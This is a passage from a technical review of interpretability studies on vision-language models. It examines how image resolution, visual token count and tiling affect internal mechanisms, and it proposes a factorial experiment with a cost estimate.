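- InternVL may have more visual tokens to lose. With 100 text tokens and equal attention scores, removing LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens multiplies the attention on each text token by 6.8. Removing the 1,792 tokens that InternVL3 makes from a 1,344 × 896 photograph multiplies it by 18.9, a much larger disturbance to the layers after the cut.
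- InternVL's encoder may receive finer detail, which could take more layers to reach the text tokens.
- The models have different numbers of layers, so the same layer number can mark a different stage of processing.
- If InternVL writes longer or more specific captions, early removal has more to spoil.
- The encoders, language models and training data all differ.

Ghosh and colleagues give no token counts or image sizes, so their curves can't be used to tell these explanations apart. They did keep the text tokens' original position numbers after the cut, which rules out a change in positions as an explanation.

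Their comparison of layers has a similar limit. One of their measures, matrix entropy, describes how evenly a layer's token vectors spread over different directions. For N tokens with vectors of length d, it can't exceed ln(min(N, d)). With vectors of length 4,096, the ceiling is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 6.4 for 576 and 8.0 for 2,880. Entropy levels are therefore not comparable between models with different token counts, or between an image and a short question. The change from layer to layer within one model is comparable, and by that standard the image tokens settled early in every model while the text tokens kept changing.

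The task also matters within each model, where the images and visual tokens stay the same. Visual tokens could be removed earlier for single-token answers than for captions. Some of that gap may come from scoring, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions but not on captions. Another test, on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, avoids this problem by scoring only the final answer. After early removal, the models were right more often when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning first. This supports the explanation that longer outputs need repeated access to the image.

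Fine-tuning restored most of the lost performance on captions but much less on ChartQA. The training targets were the complete model's answers, right or wrong, so the recovery measures how well the shortened model can imitate the complete one.

### Crossover layers in the arbitration study

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) asked why a model shown a blue banana may answer "yellow". They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to each intermediate layer, to see which answer was ahead there. The crossover is the layer where the answer that matches the image overtakes the habitual one and stays ahead at the next layer. They measured it in ten models, with 493 questions about colour and 727 about size.

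They first shrank any image that exceeded 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and each model's own software then processed the result. The cap does not equalise detail or token counts across models, because LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a 1,024 × 1,024 image to a third of its width, while InternVL2's usual rule enlarges it to 1,344 × 1,344. The table shows the published results for six of the models alongside token counts for an image of that original size, calculated from the rules described earlier.

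| Model | Visual tokens | Crossover, colour (% of depth) | Crossover, size (% of depth) | Image answer ahead at the end, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 42 | 53 | 91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 576 | 52 | 45 | 91% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | up to 2,880 | 40 | 47 | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | up to 1,369 | 71 | 64 | 75% |
| InternVL2-8B | 2,560 | 66 | 55 | 58% |
| InternVL2-26B | 2,560 | 37 | 54 | 87% |

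Token count alone doesn't determine the crossover depth. LLaVA-NeXT can have five times as many visual tokens as LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet its colour crossover comes at nearly the same depth. The 8- and 26-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2 use the same tiling rule, but their crossovers differ by 29 points. Token count may still contribute to the late crossover in InternVL2-8B, which has a long image sequence, because these comparisons don't hold the language model and training constant.

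Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that larger models cross over earlier. But on colour, the larger version of LLaVA-1.5 crosses over later than the smaller one. Both versions receive identical image input.

Their central claim is that the models encode the colour even when they answer wrongly. They measured encoding by the distance between a model's internal vectors for the blue banana and for a yellow one. Averages before the crossover ranged from 3.80 in LLaVA-NeXT to 178.60 in DeepSeek-Janus. These values can't be used to rank the models, because the scale of the vectors differs greatly between language models. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues found in *LatentLens* (2026) that the values in the largest visual-token vectors are about a hundred times smaller in one language model than in two others. For the same reason, the weak correlation across seven models between encoding strength and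 correct answers is poor evidence.

Comparisons within a model avoid the problem of scale and support the claim. The average distance for correct answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance for wrong ones. In the seven smaller models, simple classifiers trained on early layers were almost equally confident about the image's colour whether or not the final answer was right. So for this dataset, most colour failures seem to happen after the image has been encoded.

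Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that higher resolution would only strengthen the encoding and so reinforce their conclusion. That is plausible for a banana's colour, which survives heavy shrinking, but not for a sign whose letters become illegible before they reach the encoder. They also don't consider that higher resolution would add visual tokens, which could change how much the language model relies on the image relative to its learned priors.

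To test cause and effect, they copied internal vectors from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run at a layer near the crossover. Copying every token's vector changed the answer from the image's colour to the usual colour in 60% to 84% of cases, while copying only the last token's vector changed it in at most 1%. Copying only the image tokens' vectors changed 77 answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, against 78 for all tokens, and 57 in Qwen2-VL-7B, against 82 for all tokens.

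They suggest that Qwen2-VL's architecture moves some visual information into text positions. The choice of layer may also matter. They copied tokens at layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 but at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL, which gave the information more layers in which to move. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since LLaVA-OneVision also crosses over late and kept 99% of the effect. Copying text tokens alone changed almost nothing in any model, but this doesn't show that text tokens are unimportant, because later layers could still read the original image tokens.

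### Trained variants in LatentLens

Krojer and colleagues offer a better-controlled comparison because they trained nine of their models themselves, combining three image encoders with three language models. They used the same data and procedure for all nine, trained only the connector, and did not use tiles.

One method describes a visual token by searching about three million short captions for the text tokens whose internal vectors are most similar to its own. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the token's part of the image. Across all 15 models in the study, including six released ones, GPT-5 found a fitting word for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% when the logit lens was used instead.

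Two of the encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, take 336-pixel images and produce 576 tokens each, but DINOv2 was pretrained on images without any text. Its tokens were still consistently interpretable, so interpretability doesn't require language in the encoder's training or a difference in image input. The DINOv2 models also produced much worse captions than the others (4.4 out of 10, against 6.8), so interpretable tokens don't guarantee good answers.

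The third encoder, SigLIP, is the SO400M model from earlier sections. Its larger input gives 729 tokens. With LLaMA3 as the language model, 62.3% of SigLIP's tokens were interpretable, compared with 77.4% of DINOv2's. Pretraining, input size or token count could explain the gap. Changing only the language model, from LLaMA3 to Qwen2, raised SigLIP's figure to 74.3%.

For one pair, the language model OLMo with CLIP, they also changed one part of the training at a time. The image input stayed the same throughout.

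| Change | Interpretable tokens, change from 72.3% |
|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 |
| Connector reduced to one linear map | −0.2 |
| One-sentence captions | −2.5 |
| Language model trained as well | +5.5 |
| Task changed to answering "top" or "bottom" | −34.2 |
| Same task, language model trained as well | −30.2 |

The figures for each layer come from 100 image patches, so changes of a few points may be noise. The effect of the task is far too large to be noise, so training can change an internal measure by more than 30 points with resolution and token count fixed.

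Using the logit lens on released models, Neo and colleagues found that 23.7% of an object's tokens in LLaVA-1.5 matched the object's name at the best layer, compared with 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B. Token coverage could explain the gap, since Qwen2-VL merges patches, but the choice of lens is at least as good an explanation. In the trained models, the logit lens accepted 34.3% of tokens for OLMo with CLIP and 7.1% for LLaMA3 with SigLIP, while the new method accepted 72.3% and 62.3%, so most of the apparent difference between those two models came from the lens.

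Training also affects how much visual tokens change with depth. In the nine models with a frozen language model, visual tokens often stayed very similar to their input vectors through the middle layers. In the released Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model was also trained on images, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10. An early plateau in entropy, like the one Ghosh and colleagues observed, therefore doesn't mean the vectors have stopped changing.

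In all 15 models, visual tokens entering the language model most resembled text vectors from its later layers, not its first. The models use very different encoders and image schemes, so this pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of resolution.

The percentages for the released models are harder to compare. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 55% and 62%, and LLaVA-NeXT-34B between 33% and 35%. LLaVA-NeXT-34B has a larger language model and different training, but the judging procedure may also contribute to the gap. The judge assessed each token within a three-by-three-token box. That box covers 1.6% of the picture in LLaVA-1.5 but only 0.4% on a full two-by-two canvas in LLaVA-NeXT, so a word has less of the picture to match.

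## How to design a study that separates the variables

The question "does resolution change the mechanism?" is too broad for a single experiment, because source detail, token count, tile borders and unfamiliar inputs can each have a separate effect. "Mechanism" also needs a definition, and could be defined as the layers and attention heads a model needs to get its answer from the image.

### The effects and how to isolate them

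Let Yₜ(d, n, b) be the score of a model trained at setting t when it receives an image with detail d as n visual tokens, with or without tile borders b. The four effects are differences between such scores:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{detail} &= Y_t(\text{sharp},n,b)-Y_t(\text{blurred},n,b)\\
\text{tokens} &= Y_t(d,576,b)-Y_t(d,144,b)\\
\text{borders} &= Y_t(d,n,\text{tiled})-Y_t(d,n,\text{whole})\\
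\text{exposure} &= Y_{t'}(d,n,b)-Y_t(d,n,b)
\end{aligned}$$

An experimenter can measure each of the first three effects on one trained model or on models trained separately for each input. With one model, one of the inputs may be unlike those the model was trained on. Zhao and colleagues object to using separate models because this mixes the effect of more tokens with the effect of changing the model. Since both approaches have a known flaw, a study should report results from both.

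| Effect | Manipulation | Held constant | Still changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source detail at a fixed token count | Shrink the image, then enlarge it to its old size | Canvas, patches, tokens, position codes | Blur, which may be unfamiliar |
| Token count at fixed detail | Pool the output of one encoder pass to different sizes | Pixels, patches, encoder computation | Area per token, sequence length, position range |
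| Token count without new content | Copy tokens or add blank ones | The encoder's output for the picture | Sequence length, the picture's share of attention |
| Tile borders at a fixed scale | Encode one canvas whole and in tiles | Pixels, patches, object size, tokens | How much of the picture each patch can draw on, and usually the position codes |
| Training exposure at a fixed input | Give the same image to models trained at different settings | The input | All the weights that training adjusted |

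Shrinking a picture to 336 × 336 and then enlarging it to fill a 672 × 672 canvas removes detail but keeps the patch count at 2,304. The original has to be larger than 336 × 336, or the two versions will hardly differ. An experimenter can use this control to remove detail, but can't add more than the canvas's pixels can hold.

In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several of these controls on released models and confirmed this limit. They collected questions that a model got wrong from the whole image but right when it also received a sharp crop of the relevant region. Replacing that crop with one taken from the shrunken photograph made almost no difference when both crops ended up the same size in pixels.

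The table shows how many of these failures each replacement fixed on V* Bench and ZoomBench, two benchmarks of small details. The first-pass images had lost at least half their pixels. Figures in parentheses are for the same operation on a random region of equal size.

| Added to the first image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the region's tokens | 4% (1%) | 9% (4%) | 8% (1%) |
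| The region's pixels, encoded again at the same size | 20% (2%) | 27% (4%) | 21% (2%) |
| The same pixels, enlarged before encoding | 67% (1%) | 65% (2%) | 74% (2%) |

Most of the failures therefore didn't require new detail. The share that did was larger when the software had shrunk the first image more. It was 23% to 50%, depending on the benchmark, when the first image had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, and 12% to 23% when it had four times fewer.

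Ge and colleagues kept only questions that the sharp crop had fixed and set aside those on which zooming turned a right answer into a wrong one. The sharp crop therefore scores 100% by construction, and these percentages aren't average effects. Their random-region comparison is still worth copying, because a count of corrected answers means little without a baseline. A model that guesses among four options will correct a quarter of its wrong answers by guessing again.

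Pooling the output of a single encoder pass changes how many tokens the language model receives while keeping the encoder's work the same. Enlarging a crop changes both, because it also gives the encoder more patches. In an example from the same study, a region of 3 × 3 tokens becomes about 256 tokens after enlargement, and every object in it covers more patches. However, the results of pooling depend on the method used. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) notes that simply shrinking the image sometimes beats more sophisticated ways of reducing tokens. A study should therefore use one reduction method throughout and repeat a few conditions with another.

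A study can pool the encoder's output to a 12 × 12 grid, then copy each vector into a 2 × 2 block, which gives 576 tokens but only 144 distinct vectors. The copied grid has the same length and position codes as an ordinary 24 × 24 grid, so comparing the two shows the effect of the finer division. Comparing the copied grid with the original 144 tokens shows the effect of the longer sequence.

Blank tokens also lengthen the sequence, but they reduce the image's share of attention. In the earlier example of 100 text tokens and equal scores, copying the 144 image tokens to make 576 raises that share from 59% to 85%, while adding 432 blanks lowers it to 21%. If sequence length alone causes a result, both controls should reproduce it.

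A further version of the copying control removes the extra attention. With r copies of every token, the experimenter subtracts ln r from each copy's attention score, and since

$$r\,e^{\,s-\ln r}=e^{\,s},$$

the copies together weigh as much as the original token did. This holds exactly for text tokens in the first layer if the copies also share the original's position number. In later layers the copies may diverge, because each can draw on the copies before it.

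Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, used blank space in this way. They placed images on a larger white canvas, which adds tokens without changing the picture's pixels, and compared this with enlarging the picture. Padding in both directions lowered accuracy by 10% or less. Padding in one direction lowered it by 5% to 18%, even though it added fewer tokens. They conclude that dilution of attention can't be the main cause, which is well supported. They also conclude that unusual proportions disrupt the position codes, but this is less certain because a long, thin image is unfamiliar in other ways, and some models shrink the picture or use a different tile grid for such images.

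Ordinary tiling gives every tile the same position codes, so comparing a tiled canvas with one encoded whole changes the position codes as well as the borders. To keep the pixels, position codes and token count the same, an experimenter can encode the whole canvas in one pass in both conditions and, in the tiled condition, block attention between patches in different quarters. In CLIP, each quarter would also need its own copy of the summary vector, which draws on every patch and would otherwise leak information across the borders. Blocking attention cuts objects in half and also deprives whole objects of wider context. The boundary-shift test can separate these two effects.

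### What can't be matched

A single-pass model can't take in more pixels while both the token count and the area per token stay fixed, so an experimenter has to choose which of the two to match, depending on the rival explanation to be tested. If researchers think that sharper images draw more attention, and a critic replies that those images merely had more tokens, the researchers should match the token count and let the area per token vary. If the critic suspects that coarse tokens lose information about small objects, they should match the area and let the count vary. Addressing both objections requires two comparisons.

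### One model, several token counts

Matryoshka models are trained to work with several token counts using one set of weights, which takes less compute than training a separate model for each count.

*Matryoshka Multimodal Models* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) starts with the 24 × 24 grid from one CLIP pass and pools it repeatedly to give 576, 144, 36, 9 and 1 tokens. For each training example, the model answers once at each count, and training minimises the average error. *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses up to 256 learned queries. Each training step keeps only the first m queries, with m chosen at random, so the user can later choose any count up to 256.

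Changing the token count severely disrupts a model that hasn't been trained for the new count. When Cai and colleagues pooled the tokens of an ordinary LLaVA-NeXT model from 576 to 36 per view, its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 67.2 to 50.8. A model trained with 36 tokens per view scored 67.0, so almost all of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the new count rather than from having fewer tokens.

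The objection to Matryoshka models is that learning to handle many token counts may itself change how a model uses its tokens. The benchmark scores in the next table give some support to this. The table compares the Matryoshka version of LLaVA-NeXT with models that Cai and colleagues trained separately at each token count.

| Tokens per view | ChartQA, separate | ChartQA, Matryoshka | DocVQA, separate | DocVQA, Matryoshka | TextVQA, separate | TextVQA, Matryoshka |
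|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 59.3 | 59.0 | 75.4 | 72.6 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| 144 | 55.3 | 57.0 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| 36 | 45.4 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 55.9 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Loss from 576 to 36 | 13.9 | 8.7 | 18.5 | 16.7 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

The paper describes the Matryoshka model as at least as good as the separate models, though it scored lower on DocVQA at every token count. The last row matters more for study design, because it shows that the effect of token count looks smaller with the Matryoshka model than with the separate models, by 37% on ChartQA, 10% on DocVQA and 31% on TextVQA. Part of the reason may be that the Matryoshka model trained on each example at five token counts, while the separate models each trained on it at one.

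Both the language model and the encoder seem to adapt during Matryoshka training. Freezing the language model during this training lowered the DocVQA score at 36 tokens per view from 55.9 to 44.1. The encoder learns to produce vectors that remain useful after averaging, which an ordinary encoder is not trained to do.

The query version also makes claims about mechanism harder to support. Hu and colleagues show heatmaps that highlight the main object with 8 tokens and local details with 256. But their training always keeps the first queries and often drops the later ones, which pushes general information into the first few. The shift from general to local may therefore come from the training method, and only a few example images show it. Pooling is better for internal measurements because each token keeps a fixed place in the picture.

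A Matryoshka model is useful for exploring many token counts cheaply, provided that a few separately trained models confirm the main results.

### Studies that come close

No published study appears to train models on crossed levels of source detail and token count and then compare their internals, though several include parts of this design.

*LatentLens* is the closest match for token-matched training with internal measurements. Krojer and colleagues trained models in the same way on two encoders that each produce 576 tokens, but they varied the encoder rather than the detail in the image.

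In *Scaling Capability in Token Space*, Li and colleagues trained one base model with 256 learned queries, then adapted it to nine other token counts between 1 and 768, using a tenth of the data each time. All ten models together needed about 1.9 times the data of a single full run. But the 256-token model was trained far more at its own setting than the others were at theirs. The researchers also kept the language model frozen, so the study couldn't show how a language model adapts to longer sequences. Their measurements of distances between internal states came from text-only language models processing pairs of written answers.

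Schild and de Melo compared Qwen2-VL-2B's internal representations of the same content at different places on a canvas, without retraining the model. The representations grew more alike in the later layers of the image encoder, and differences due to location reappeared only in the later layers of the language model. Their attention maps cover only images on which the model's answer had changed from right to wrong, so they can't show whether attention also spreads out when the answer stays right.

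*ResVision (2026)* measures source detail inside a model by comparing how well a simple linear classifier recovers fine structure from an encoder's first patch vectors and from the final visual tokens. The classifier does worse on the final tokens, so some detail can be lost between the image and the language model even when the input is sharp.

### A factorial study of a small model

Nobody has run the study proposed below. In a factorial study, researchers test every combination of the chosen settings, which shows whether one variable's effect depends on another.

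The model would combine CLIP-L with Qwen-1.5-0.5B, the small language model that LLaVA's developers used in their grid experiments. Their SO400M encoder would be awkward because its grid is 27 patches wide, which doesn't divide evenly by two or four. Every condition would place the image on a 672 × 672 canvas, which gives 48 × 48 patches, and would omit the thumbnail. Pooling 2 × 2 blocks of patches leaves 576 tokens, and pooling 4 × 4 blocks leaves 144. Both block sizes line up with the borders between quarters of the canvas.

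| Source detail | Tokens the language model receives | Attention in the encoder | Combinations | Runs with three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 or 672 pixels | 144 | Whole canvas or separate quarters | 4 | 12 |
| 336 or 672 pixels | 144, copied to 576 | Whole canvas or separate quarters | 4 | 12 |
| 336 or 672 pixels | 576 | Whole canvas or separate quarters | 4 | 12 |
| 672 pixels | 144 and 432 blanks | Whole canvas | 1 | 3 |
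| 672 pixels | 576 | Ordinary tiles with repeated position codes | 1 | 3 |
| 672 pixels | 144, 144 copied to 576, or 576, chosen at random at each step | Whole canvas | 1 | 3 |

The last row is a Matryoshka model. It trains with one token setting per step, so it gets as many training steps as the other models and avoids the extra training in Cai and colleagues' version.

The researchers would then test all 45 models on all twelve inputs from the first three rows. Comparing models on the same input shows the effect of training exposure and requires no further training.

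A seed sets the connector's starting values and the order of the training examples. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. The main effect of detail compares 18 runs with 18 others and has a standard error of 0.33 points, so the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.9 points. Testing the most interesting question, whether extra tokens help more when the image has more detail, means comparing differences between groups of six runs, which raises the smallest effect the study could reliably detect to about 2.3 points. The first three runs should use the same combination with different seeds, to check the assumed standard deviation before the rest begin. More seeds wouldn't show whether the results hold for other encoders or language models.

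**Behavioural measures.** The main score would be the log-odds of the correct answer, which Ge and colleagues also used:

$$\log p(\text{correct})-\log\sum_{\text{other options}}p(\text{option}).$$

It detects changes too small to flip an answer, and it doesn't depend on how the model formats its reply. On one benchmark, for example, Li and colleagues saw scores drop at 384 and 512 tokens because models wrote out box coordinates instead of choosing an option, and they refitted the curve without those points. A rule set in advance would have decided whether to exclude the points before anyone saw the results. The test questions should include a set that depends on small details and a set that doesn't, such as POPE. If blurring also lowers scores on the second set, the blur itself is probably confusing the model.

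**Internal measures.** Three would be enough:

- A linear classifier tries to identify a small letter from the average of the visual tokens that cover it. Averaging gives the classifier an input of the same size in every condition. This measure checks that blurring removed detail and that sharp images delivered it to the language model.
- From a chosen layer onward, the experimenter replaces every visual token with its average over many other images. The cut-off layer is the earliest one from which this replacement costs less than a tenth of the log-odds the image had added.
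- The experimenter replaces the output of one attention head at a time with its average and records how far the log-odds fall. Qwen-1.5-0.5B has 24 layers of 16 heads, so each model gets a profile of 384 numbers. All the models start from the same language model, so the profiles can be compared head by head.

Attention would be a secondary measure, calculated for each head before averaging. The researchers should report the internal measures for all questions and separately for those that both models in a comparison answer correctly, because a model that fails more often will differ on these measures for that reason alone.

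### Which results would support which claims

Schild and de Melo made a table that assigns each pattern of right and wrong answers to a cause. For example, if an answer turns wrong at the same token count whether they pad the image or enlarge it, they attribute the error to attention dilution. But the range of position codes also grows with the token count, so that pattern has at least two possible causes. Such a table should therefore also list the causes that each result doesn't rule out.

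| Result | Claim it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images raise scores on small details at every token count, and the cut-off layer and head profile stay the same | Detail improves the input to an unchanged mechanism | Whether larger models behave the same way |
| 576 distinct tokens beat 144, but copied tokens don't | Finer division of the picture helps | Whether a better reduction method would close the gap |
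| Copied tokens do as well as 576 distinct ones, and both beat 144 | A longer sequence helps by itself | Whether the cause is attention share or extra computation, which the blanks would help to decide |
| The cut-off layer moves with copied tokens as much as with distinct ones, and doesn't move with detail | Token count changes the mechanism, and source detail doesn't | Whether length or position range is responsible |
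| The cut-off layer or head profile changes with detail at a fixed token count | Source detail changes the mechanism | Whether blurred training images taught the model a different strategy |
| Separate quarters hurt only questions about objects on a border | Cutting objects does the damage | How much a thumbnail would repair |
| Separate quarters hurt all questions about equally | Patches need wider context | Whether more encoder training would help |
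| An internal measure changes on unfamiliar inputs but not between models trained and tested on their own inputs | Unfamiliarity causes the change | How much exposure removes it |

To support a claim about mechanism, the difference between conditions would have to be clearly larger than the difference between seeds of the same condition. A claim that nothing changed needs a margin set in advance, such as one layer for the cut-off, because a small shift is easy to miss with three seeds.

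The design keeps the canvas size fixed, so it can't show what happens when an object covers more patches. Testing that would require another canvas size, which would also change the area per token or the token count.

### Cost

The best guide to training time is a small model that LLaVA's developers trained in 4 hours and 12 minutes, using a two-by-two grid and at most 915 visual tokens. At that rate, 45 runs would take 189 hours. They needed about 16 minutes to run a trained model on nine benchmarks at their smallest settings, so 540 such tests would take another 144 hours. Adding 50% for internal measurements and failed runs brings the total to about 500 hours.

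This estimate assumes the same hardware and training data. The proposed model uses fewer patches and tokens than LLaVA, but its encoder compares all 2,304 patches with each other when it processes the whole canvas, which offsets some of the reduction in compute. The developers don't say how many GPUs they used. If they used eight, the study would need about 4,000 GPU-hours, or $8,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

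A larger model would need far more compute. Hu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for 34 hours on eight A6000 GPUs, or 272 GPU-hours. Forty-five such runs would take more than 12,000 GPU-hours before any testing. Running the full study on the small model and then repeating only the two or three most informative comparisons at 7 billion parameters would take less compute.
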